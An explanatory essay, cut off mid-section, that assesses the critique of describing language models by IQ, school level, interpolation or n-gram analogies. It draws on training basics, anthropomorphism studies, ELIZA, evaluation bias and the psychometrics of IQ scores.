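# Critiques of describing language models by IQ, school level, interpolation and n-gram models

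## Four familiar descriptions of language models and the case against them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such models. Explanations for the general public tend to describe LLMs in more familiar terms. Some commentators give a model an IQ, and some give it a school level, from "a smart high schooler" up to a PhD. Others say it interpolates its training data, meaning that it fills the gaps between examples, or call it a big n-gram model. An n-gram model is an older and much simpler kind of program that predicts the next word from counts of which words have followed which.

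Critics argue that these descriptions reflect human habits of thought more than they reflect the models. This criticism combines several claims, and some could be right and others wrong. To judge them, a reader needs a rough idea of how developers build and test language models.

### How developers make and test a language model

The network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything. The model's context is the sequence of tokens it uses to make a prediction, which may include the user's question, the earlier conversation and any documents the surrounding software has added. The network passes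 lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic to compute, from the context, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion of them.

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains how language models are trained, using the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good prediction gives "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "apocalypse" almost none. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about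 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Developers repeat this process over vast numbers of web pages, books and transcripts. They call it pretraining and the resulting model a base model.

A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering. The journalist Kelsey Piper installed an old one, GPT-2, on her laptop for The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model carried on with an invented clause about a president who resigned under fire. In ordinary text, Piper explains, a bare answer seldom follows such a phrase. (GPT-2 is also a tiny model by current standards, as she admits, so the contrast with today's assistants is not due to later training alone.)

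Developers make an assistant by continuing to train the same weights. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems, and many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The AI researcher Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, adds that models are under commercial pressure, because companies select among versions by testing which ones keep users coming back. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that instruction tuning and RLHF change the weights that hold the model's knowledge rather than add a separate filter. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the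 model.

A benchmark is a set of standard questions with known correct answers, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. GSM8K has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of mathematics problems from undergraduate to research level. A score measures the model together with the software around it. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that let a language model query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

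### The four descriptions in use

ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 an IQ of 136, higher than 99% of humans. The score comes from Tracking AI, a site that tests models on unpublished puzzle questions so that the answers are less likely to have been in their training data. An IQ is a position among people, on a scale whose average is 100, so giving a model an IQ compares it with people. The report warns that the score mainly reflects abstract reasoning and pattern recognition, and doesn't cover factual accuracy, tool use or planning long tasks.

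Describing a model by school level places it on a scale that most readers know partly from their own education. Mitchell notes in an essay in The Yale Review that people now routinely describe AI systems as having "PhD-level intelligence".

The economist DeLong (2025) wrote "It's not reasoning, it's interpolation" in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, and called language models "kernel-smoother functions" in its full title. A kernel smoother estimates the value at a new point by averaging the known values around it, giving the most weight to the nearest ones.

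People often describe language models as n-gram models without using the term. Piper quotes the writer Tyler Austin Harper, who argued in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that AI is a con. Harper says language models write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Read literally, this describes an n-gram model that predicts each word from only the one before it. Harper may not have meant it so literally, but a reader with no other source would think language models work roughly that way.

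Describing a model by an IQ or a degree compares it to a person, so people expect from it what they would expect from someone with that score or degree. Describing it as interpolation or an n-gram model compares it to a procedure simple enough to picture, so people assume it has the limits of that procedure. The psychologists Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call the dismissive kind of description "Justaism", as in "just next-token predictors". According to Lin, slogans of both kinds are based on a real feature of the models, and the mistake is to treat that feature as the whole.

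### Three claims inside the critique

An objection to "PhD-level" or "glorified autocomplete" may be about where the description comes from, whether it fits, or what it leads people to expect.

The claim about origins is that people use the description out of habit, whatever the models are like. Karpathy points out that animal intelligence is the only kind anyone had known before. Mitchell partly blames fluent chatbots that speak in the first person. Both sides make this charge. DeLong tells anyone whom a language model reminds of a brain that "you're projecting", while Piper suspects that the autocomplete line is popular partly because it is reassuring. Evidence for any of this has to come from studying people, through surveys or through experiments that change how a chatbot presents itself and record whether users judge it differently. Lin cites studies in which humanlike cues in the interface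 changed users' judgements of accuracy and risk. Even a firm result of that sort would leave open whether the description is correct, since a description people use out of habit can still be true.

Whether a description fits language models can be judged from tests of what they do and from interpretability research, which studies the internal computations that produce their outputs. Strange Loop Canon's *LLMs have special intelligence, not general, and that's plenty*, an essay from March 2024, opens by reporting that Anthropic's Claude 3 had beaten the average human IQ. It then lists what the model could not do, including crosswords, sudoku and mazes. People who have read widely tend to be clever in general, so one is a sign of the other, but this did not hold for Claude 3. Its failures are not evidence about the models of 2026, though the same kind of mismatch can recur with other tasks.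 The essay also shows how criticism of one description relies on another. It rejects human-style intelligence as the right term, then concludes that the models can "interpolate" between existing works but cannot generalise beyond them.

The remaining claim is that the description leads people to wrong predictions. To test it, some people would forecast a model's performance with the description in mind, others would forecast without it or with a rival description, and researchers would compare their accuracy. Karpathy and Piper both make claims about which descriptions help or hurt prediction. Karpathy expects people who think of an LLM as they would of an animal to predict it badly. Piper holds that for almost all tasks on a computer, the best prediction of what Claude will do is what a very smart and very motivated human would do. A reader replied under her article that this was hyperbole,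 since Claude could not really operate software through its graphical interface. Neither Karpathy nor Piper tested their claim this way.

Mitchell notes that the makers of human tests could assume that no test-taker had memorised large parts of the internet, so a score may not predict the same things about a model as it does about a person. People also take consistency for granted in one another. Someone who answers an easy question correctly will normally do so again if it is repeated the next day in slightly different words. iClarified's *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations.

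A description of a language model can predict its behavior well even if it is wrong about how the model works. "A keen and clever colleague" is probably a poor account of what goes on inside Claude, but it would have helped Piper predict what happened when she told Claude that her modified video game had crashed and that a screenshot was on the desktop. Claude found the screenshot, read the error message and repaired the code. A correct description can also be a poor guide to behavior. Language models do output probabilities for the next token, but someone who knew only that would hardly have predicted the repair.

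### Objective, behaviour and computation

Much of the disagreement about whether these descriptions fit language models arises because people are talking about different things. A description may be about the training objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers), the input-output behaviour (what text the model produces for a given context), or the internal computation (the steps by which the network gets from the context to the output).

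Theாstatement "the model deals with only one token at a time" is true of the pretraining objective, because each term in the cross-entropy concerns a single next token, but it is false of the computation in at least some cases. Keller and Eisenmann report work by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, who traced the activity inside a language model as it wrote rhyming verse. The network had already picked out candidate rhyme words before it produced the start of the new line. The model's output alone would not have revealed this, since a reader can see that the finished couplet rhymes but cannot tell when the network picked out the rhyme word.

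Training favours correct predictions however the network arrives at them, and choosing the rhyme first presumably makes the middle of a line easier to predict. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), calls it "a confusion of levels" to infer a model's computation from its training objective. He compares training with evolution, which shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, although a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that the objective reveals little about how a model fulfils it.

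This argument blocks an inference but gives no positive reason to think that the computation is sophisticated. An n-gram model has the same objective as a base LLM, since its counts give the best fit to the training text when a prediction may depend only on the last few tokens, but it computes its predictions by looking them up in a table. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) gives an example of what such a table misses, the similarity between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs". An LLM can detect this similarity because it represents words as lists of numbers that training adjusts. Since both programs have the same objective, we cannot infer from the objective alone which computation a program performs.

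It is also risky to infer a model's computation from its behaviour. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, reports that when the engineer Horace He tested GPT-4 in 2023 on problems from a coding competition site, it solved ten out of ten posted before 2021 and none out of ten posted later. The model's training data ended in 2021, so it probably solved the older problems from memory. Anyone who had seen only those results could have mistaken them for skill. However, a finding about behaviour can still be valuable even if the mechanism is simple. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, whose response to temperature is real and repeatable even though the device is "just" a strip of two metals.

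The distinction also resolves most of the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a next-token predictor. Piper denies that today's assistants are simply next-token predictors. A commenter replied that it is an objective fact that all LLMs are, at every stage. The commenter is right that a model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, however much further training it gets. But Piper is right about the training objective, because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights towards responses that earn a reward, whether or not they resemble ordinary text.

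An IQ score or a school level is based on behaviour, namely answers to test questions, though people usually hear a claim about some ability behind the answers. Interpolation is harder to classify. DeLong wrote his post to dispute Scott Cunningham's enthusiastic account of the rhyme finding, but DeLong's description and the finding may be compatible. The finding concerns intermediate steps, while interpolation, on one reading, concerns only where the outputs fall in relation to the training data. A network could prepare its rhymes in advance and still produce nothing outside the range of its examples. The finding counts against DeLong only if "kernel smoother" names the procedure the network carries out. The n-gram description is naturally read as naming a procedure, so it is more open than the others to challenge from what researchers find inside the models.

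## Why people reach for familiar categories

Several habits might lead people to describe language models as they do, and researchers studied some of these habits long before the models existed. Some lead people to credit a program with a mind or with abilities it lacks. Another leads them to discount what a program does because a person would do it differently.

### Seeing a mind in a machine

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. David Hume called it a universal tendency, but people do it more with some things than with others. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain this variation. The first is knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other agent, so they use that knowledge to reason about unfamiliar things, especially things that seem human.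 The second is the wish to understand and predict what other agents do, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, which makes lonely people more likely to see human traits in a pet or a gadget.

A chatbot seems likely to trigger all of these, because it writes fluently in the first person, its answers are hard to predict, and it is available at any hour. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper about robots, lists voice and gestures among the cues that make people anthropomorphize. Chatbots with a voice mode have at least the first of these cues.

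Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the part of the theory about prediction. They first asked two groups of students, 49 and 63 people, how often their computers went wrong. Students with more trouble were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52) or behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34). Other factors could explain this, such as how much a student knew about computers, so the researchers varied predictability in the next study. Thirty-two people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, a furry alarm clock. In one version, the owner could program Clocky to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed the snooze button. In the other, the owner could not control which of these Clocky did. The researchers told participants to take the questions literally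 and asked them to rate each gadget from 1 to 7 on whether it had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions.

The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so the higher average does not simply reflect liking them more. Unpredictability made people slightly more willing to see a mind in a gadget such as an alarm clock, but most remained unwilling, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale.

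Even ratings that sound literal might be figurative, so the team scanned the brains of 23 volunteers as they judged the same kind of gadgets. The activity was similar to what occurs when people think about other people's minds. This suggests that the ratings were more than a manner of speaking, although brain activity is indirect evidence of belief. In the last experiment, anthropomorphizing a thing made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. But people can feel that they understand a thing without predicting it any better, so it is risky to judge a description of language models by how much it seems to explain.

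Research on chatbots faces the same problem of interpretation. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) objects that recent studies, including Colombatto and Fleming (2024) and Dreksler et al. (2025), treat what people say about chatbots as what they believe. A person can say that ChatGPT "cares" without believing it. The attitude behind such a remark may also differ between settings, such as a private journal and a public statement. A survey in which many users call a chatbot conscious therefore shows how people talk, but researchers need further evidence to tell how many of them believe it.

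Specialists talk this way too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often computer scientists write about their systems as they would about people. Their method takes a sentence about a "model" or "system", hides that word, and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

A = log(P_human / P_non-human),

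where P_human is the combined probability of "he" and "she", and P_non-human is the probability of "it". A sentence counts as anthropomorphic if A is above zero, meaning that a human pronoun fits better. Among abstracts that mention LLMs, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. In the whole sample of 158,847 computer-science abstracts it rose from 34% to 40%.

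These figures measure wording, some of which is standard vocabulary in the field. A researcher who writes that a model "hallucinates" may not think the model is like a human. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the wording reflects deeper assumptions, such as that tests made for humans are the right way to measure a model. They may be right, but counting pronouns can't show whether researchers hold those assumptions.

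### What happened with ELIZA

Most discussions of chatbots and anthropomorphism go back to ELIZA, a conversation program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he never intended it as a chatbot. As Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA*, the program scans the user's sentence for keywords and gives priority to the one with the highest rank. Each keyword has templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for building a reply. One template fits any sentence in which "you" comes before "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule drops the opening words and puts "hate" into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints an all-purpose remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

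Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that users likewise credit the program with background knowledge and reasoning that they supply themselves.

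The best-known reaction to ELIZA came from Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Berry and Ciston (2024), who searched the archives for her, quote his 1967 and 1976 accounts. By 1976 he was writing that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". IEEE Spectrum reports that users' sense of intimacy with ELIZA lasted even after he explained that it understood nothing.

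The evidence for this famous case is thin. It consists mainly of one man's recollections, with no count of how many users reacted this way and how many did not. Berry and Ciston found several versions of the sample conversation he published, and they suspect he assembled it from more than one. They also wondered whether the secretary was a composite figure, though they later reported that they were fairly sure of her name. Her request does not show that she believed the program understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

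ELIZA shows that a program can hold a conversation well enough for people to confide in it, even if it has no knowledge of the subject. Researchers now use "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than is warranted. Using the term requires knowing how much understanding is warranted. This is easy to establish for ELIZA because Weizenbaum published its rules, which contain no information about topics such as boats.

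### Filling in abilities nobody has seen

People who deny that a chatbot has a mind can still overestimate it if they rely on regularities that hold among people. The oldest example is the link between fluent speech and thought. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Descartes considered the appropriate use of words in any situation to be the only reliable outward sign of thought. Until recently, machines gave people little reason to doubt this, because none could keep up a varied conversation. Coherent, responsive text gives the impression of a mind whether or not there is enough evidence for one. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the experience of seeing faces in clouds.

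People use the same reasoning to infer other abilities from one. Strange Loop Canon, for example, points out that people take wide reading as a sign of cleverness. The sign is presumably reliable among people because they have limited time and have to follow much of what they read to remember it. At the essay's assumed pace of 300 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would read about three billion words in sixty years, and hardly anyone comes close. Developers train language models on hundreds of billions of words or more. A model can therefore have knowledge that would suggest exceptional ability in a person, without having that person's other abilities.

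This is ordinary induction, and a sensible person with no experience of language models would reason this way. But all the cases behind the inference are human. Someone might expect a system that solves graduate-level physics problems to find its way through a drawn maze because the physicists they know can. This expectation need not involve any belief about what the system feels or wants. Claude 3 could not find its way through such a maze in 2024.

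The essay in Strange Loop Canon argues from everyday experience, so it makes the habit plausible without measuring it. An experiment could show people a correct answer to a hard question, tell some that a person wrote it and others that a model did, and ask both groups which easier questions the author would get right. If the two groups made similar predictions, people would be applying to models what they expect of humans. If predictions about the model were more cautious, users would already be correcting for the difference, presumably in part because of their experience with chatbots.

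### Counting only the human way

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe the opposite habit, an anthropocentric bias that leads people to judge language models by human standards without good reason and to refuse to recognise competence that differs from the human kind. Their argument depends on the distinction between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is what its computations could achieve under ideal conditions. Psychologists have long accepted that performance can overstate or understate competence, since a student who cheats can pass without the knowledge and an anxious student can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that LLM researchers are quick to suspect that a model succeeded without the competence, but seldom ask whether a model that failed might have it.

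They call it "auxiliary oversight" when a tester concludes that a model lacks an ability, although the model failed for some other reason. In one of their examples, a tester can ask a model which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it answer 1 or 2. Or the tester can skip the question and check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gives better results. The first also requires the model to make explicit judgements about grammar, which is a different skill from keeping track of grammar.

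Comparisons with people can go wrong for the same reason. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

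A model can also fail because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step as many times as the tester chooses before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks". Its weights were the same throughout, so a tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have underestimated what it could do.

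This defence is open to abuse, because a model's defender can call any step the model failed "auxiliary". A dispute over letter puzzles, such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", shows how hard it can be to tell whether that label is justified. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' performance dropped, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to count, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet on the page. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability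 being tested. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the demand. The second is harder to check, because people can reasonably disagree about whether keeping one's place in a sequence is part of reasoning by analogy.

The bias also affects how people judge models' successes. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model that solves a problem differently from humans cannot have solved it in a general way. If a network learns a method of addition that works for any numbers, it can add, even if people use a different method. A network that only stored a huge table of sums could not add, because it would have no answer for a sum outside the table.

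One could argue that human cognition is the obvious standard for judging LLMs, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and LLMs learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a starting point. They object to making it a requirement, because that could rule out a system before anyone tested it, just as a definition of addition that mentioned neurons would rule out every computer.

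Millière and Rathkopf's examples show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are or whether a bias in favour of humans causes them. They only suspect that researchers overcorrect because they want to counteract anthropomorphism, which is a fairly respectable motive.

### Pictures, technical terms and the word "reflex"

Critics of the word "interpolation" sometimes blame the way people picture it. Most people first learn the idea from a curve drawn through dots on paper. A new point usually falls between old ones, and estimating its height looks simple. Describing a language model's inputs takes far more than two or three dimensions, and intuitions about what lies "between" the data may not hold there. The drawing plausibly shapes what people think interpolation can achieve. Testing this would require teaching the concept with and without the drawing and comparing what the learners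 then expect of a model.

People like to have a mental picture. When Experimental History published an essay describing AI as a "bag of words", one reader commented that they would now imagine an old whisky bag full of dented Scrabble tiles. Another objected that the metaphor describes humans equally well. These two comments are only an illustration.

"Cognitive reflex" is an awkward name for the habit of describing language models in familiar categories, because a reflex is fast and needs no training. The name may suit anthropomorphism, which Ibrahim and Cheng call automatic and unconscious. But interpolation and n-gram models began as technical terms, in mathematics and the statistical study of language respectively, and people have to learn such terms before they can apply them. For example, the economist DeLong's description of ChatGPT as a kernel smoother required knowing what a kernel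 smoother is.

Specialists can also reach for familiar categories out of habit, and the psychology of anthropomorphism allows for this. Waytz and colleagues note that if something brings to mind a more applicable concept than "human", the wish to understand it may lead people to that concept instead. For an economist who has fitted curves for decades, smoothing may well come to mind sooner than a person does. Weizenbaum described a related habit among programmers. Once someone explains a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops regarding the program as intelligent. A technical description can therefore be habitual without being a reflex. "Reflex" describes a casual remark about autocomplete much better than an argument in which someone specifies which statistical procedure they mean and explains why.

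### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if habit explains why people call a language model a smart graduate or a mere autocomplete, it does not follow from this alone that the description is wrong. Debunking arguments that draw this conclusion commit what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Freire and colleagues avoid it. They explain why fluent text gives the impression of a mind, but add that this does not make every psychological attribution to an AI system mistaken.

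An origin can still matter, and a little probability theory shows when. Let F be the claim that the description fits, and let B be the fact that people believe it. Then

P(F | B) / P(not F | B) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × [P(B | F) / P(B | not F)].

The last factor is how likely people are to hold the belief if it is true, divided by how likely they are to hold it if it is false. Suppose F has a probability of 30% before we consider what people believe. If habit would lead 90% of people to the belief in either case, the last factor is 1 and the probability stays at 30%. If 90% would believe it when it is true and only 30% when it is false, the probability rises to about 56%. So when people would form the belief out of habit regardless of the facts, their belief is not evidence either way. Lowering the probability below 30% would take evidence that the description does not match the model.

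ELIZA's users felt understood, but that feeling was poor evidence of understanding, because a program with a short list of templates was enough to produce it. The list of templates shows that ELIZA did not understand boats. If Weizenbaum had kept the program secret and published only the story about his secretary, readers would have learned more about people than about the program.

The habit is still somewhat sensitive to the facts. Freire and colleagues summarise an evolutionary account in which people detect agents too readily because mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. This tendency produces many false alarms, but it also picks up real predators, so an alarm is still some evidence of a predator. The gadget experiment also suggests a modest distortion, since unpredictability moved the ratings by a third of a point on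 a seven-point scale.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with the chatbot ELIZA but lasts with an LLM. If so, people's impressions respond to something in the systems. Freire and colleagues reply that LLMs can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might just make the illusion stronger. The second reply is fair if "agent" implies consciousness, since a system without it might converse equally well. It is much weaker if the question is whether the model can follow an argument or keep track of a story, because a long conversation tests that directly, though imperfectly.

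Debunking arguments can also be made against dismissive descriptions. Weizenbaum described the feeling that a program is nothing special once it has been explained. Any program consists of steps that a person could follow one at a time, so this feeling would arise for a brilliant program as well as a trivial one, and it is not evidence of which kind a language model is. Nor does the suspicion that people call models autocomplete because it comforts them show that they are wrong, since the description could be both comforting and accurate.

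A belief's origin in habit also matters less once the belief has other support. Ibrahim and Cheng credit anthropomorphic thinking with helping to inspire chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to work step by step as a person might. The prompting improved results on complex tasks, which is good evidence for the technique, wherever the idea came from, but weaker evidence that the model reasons like a person. Ibrahim and Cheng report another explanation for the improvement, that the prompt steers the model towards training text in which people explain their solutions.

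An IQ score for a language model is based on the model's answers to an actual test. Whether people are right to interpret it as they would a person's score depends on how the test converts answers into a score, and on whether that method is still valid when a model takes the test.

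## What an IQ score means for people and for models

Psychologists calculate a person's IQ by counting their right answers on a test and working out how unusual that count is among people. This doesn't measure intelligence directly, the way a ruler measures length.

### From right answers to an IQ

The designers of an IQ test start with items, the individual questions. These may be word analogies, number series or matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing, works out the rule behind the grid and picks the shape that completes it. The designers give the items to a norm sample, a group of people who resemble the population the test is for. Suppose the number of right answers in this sample has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean). Someone with X right answers then gets

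z = (X − μ) / σ and IQ = 100 + 15z.

So z is the person's distance from the average in standard deviations, and the second formula only changes the units. If scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of people score below 115 and about 98% score below 130.

The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and an IQ of 140 is not twice as much of anything as an IQ of 70. The mean is also that of a particular group of people at a particular time. According to Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo*, average scores on a given test rise by a few points every three or four years, so designers release harder tests every 15 to 20 years to return the average to 100. Tomoe Kanaya of Cornell University and her colleagues found that the share of American schoolchildren classed as intellectually disabled was lowest near the end of a test's run and jumped when a harder test replaced it. The children had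 presumably not changed much, but psychologists were comparing them with a different sample.

The psychologist Russell Warne (2026), in *What Is the Highest IQ Ever Recorded?*, written for a company that sells an IQ test, warns that standard IQ tests become unreliable at the extremes. One possible reason, at the high end, is that so few people score there. On a bell curve, about one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or more, so a norm sample of 2,000 people would contain about one of them, far too few to calibrate that end of the scale. Dolan (2026), in *What is the highest IQ ever recorded?*, reports that specialists in mental testing are sceptical of figures such as the 228 often credited to the columnist Marilyn vos Savant.

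### The trait behind the answers

An IQ would interest few people if it only told them how someone does on puzzles. Psychologists treat the answers as signs of a latent trait, an unobserved quantity such as intelligence. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the usual model of how the trait and the answers are related. In common notation it is

X_i = τ_i + λ_i·η + ε_i.

Here X_i is the test-taker's score on item i, and η is the latent trait, measured from the average. The intercept τ_i is the expected score for someone with average η. The loading λ_i is how much the expected score rises for each unit of η. The error ε_i covers everything else, such as lucky guesses and distraction.

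In an invented example, a test item has τ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, with η in standard deviations. A person of average ability gets it right half the time, and someone one standard deviation higher gets it right 70% of the time. (A straight line only approximates a probability, since it would eventually pass 1, so test designers often use an S-shaped curve instead.) A language model that saw the item and its answer during training might get it right 95% of the time, whatever its ability, so its τ is 0.95 and its λ is zero. A researcher who applies the human values solves 0.95 = 0.5 + 0.2η, gets η = 2.25 and reports an IQ of 134. That score is unrelated to the trait because the human values don't apply to the model.

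The comparison would have been sound if the item had had the same τ and λ for the model as for people, a condition called measurement invariance. Formally, F(X | η, g) = F(X | η), where F is the distribution of scores and g is the group. This means that once we know a test-taker's η, knowing their group does not help us predict their answers. Researchers usually check this by estimating τ and λ separately in each group and testing whether they match. If only the loadings (λ) match, scores rise with the trait at the same rate in both groups, but some items may still be easier for one group for reasons unrelated to the trait, so the groups' averages are not comparable.

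Invariance can fail even when the same people take the same exam twice. The blogger Cremieux describes a study by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad of students who retook a medical college admissions exam. The students' first scores correlated with their intelligence but not with their memory. On the retest, the correlation with intelligence fell and the correlation with memory rose considerably. Only the first scores predicted the students' grades over three years. So a higher score on the second attempt did not indicate a better student, although the questions and the marking were unchanged.

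### One model with two IQs

In another invented example, a matrix test has 35 items, and people in the norm sample averaged 20 right answers with a standard deviation of 5. Someone describes the items in words and gives them to a language model, which gets 30 right. That is two standard deviations above the human average, an IQ of 130. When the same model receives the items as images, it gets 12 right. That is 1.6 standard deviations below the average, an IQ of 76, which is lower than about 95% of people.

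Averaging the model's raw scores gives 21 and an IQ of 103, which describes the model badly in either format. The IQ of 130 on the typed puzzles compares the model with people who did a somewhat different task. Whoever typed out the puzzles had already decided which features of each shape to mention, while the people in the norm sample saw pictures and had to notice those features themselves. It may still be right to prefer the 130, on the grounds that the model reasons well and only sees badly.

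Testing a new norm sample on the typed items would fix that problem, but the model would still have two very different scores. A single IQ is useful for people because a person's score in one format predicts their score in the other reasonably well. For this model, the same prediction would be wrong by more than 50 points. Without evidence that one trait produces both scores, it makes sense to report both and say which format each came from.

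In June 2025, Mr. Branding (2025) posted a list of models' scores on the Mensa Norway test, an online puzzle test. OpenAI's o3 has an IQ of 133 on that list, and the version that took the test through images has 86. Claude 4 Sonnet has 118 without images and 97 with them. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), from the same month, also ranks models that use images below text-only ones. It puts Claude 4 Sonnet at 127, so two lists published about a week apart differ by nine points on the same model and test. The gap between text and image scores may have changed since then.

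### How models do on IQ tests

The standard clinical tests were a poor fit for early language models because, as *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* points out, the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests require a candidate who can listen, look and sometimes handle objects. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless compared language models and models that process images with human norms on the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale.

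*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared question types more broadly, giving 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, an IQ test with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual puzzles. The test was a self-scoring one from 1996, according to *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026). The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero.

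The smallest models had IQ scores between 89 and 110, and the largest between 111 and 131. GPT-4 got 79% of the verbal questions right and 53% of the numerical ones. The best models scored about 125 on text and about 103 on visual puzzles. No model got more than 20% of the missing-number questions right, and every model scored zero at counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern.

A person could plausibly have a 22-point gap between verbal and visual scores. It would be much stranger for someone to fail every item in one section while outscoring about 95% of people on text. The cause of the gap is hard to tell because the visual sections had different questions from the verbal ones, so the models may have had trouble with the images, with spatial reasoning or with both. All of these models are also old now, so their failures on particular puzzles don't show what current models can do.

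The study also leaves it unclear what an IQ score belongs to, however good the models are. Microsoft's Bing Chat offered creative, balanced and precise modes, which used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The modes got different IQs, with creative the highest at up to 132. Abdelkarim and colleagues also had one model criticise another's answers before a second attempt. Small models improved when a large model criticised them, and large models got worse when a small model did. A person's score also varies with sleep or nerves, but it is fairly clear who took the test. In this study, the IQ could belong to the weights, to the weights with a certain instruction, or to a pair of models.

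### Does the test still measure the same thing?

A high score on an IQ test, like GPT-4's success on coding problems it had probably memorised, does not show how the test-taker got it. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a small computer program that did well on IQ tests, but one would hardly call it intelligent in the way a person with the same scores is.

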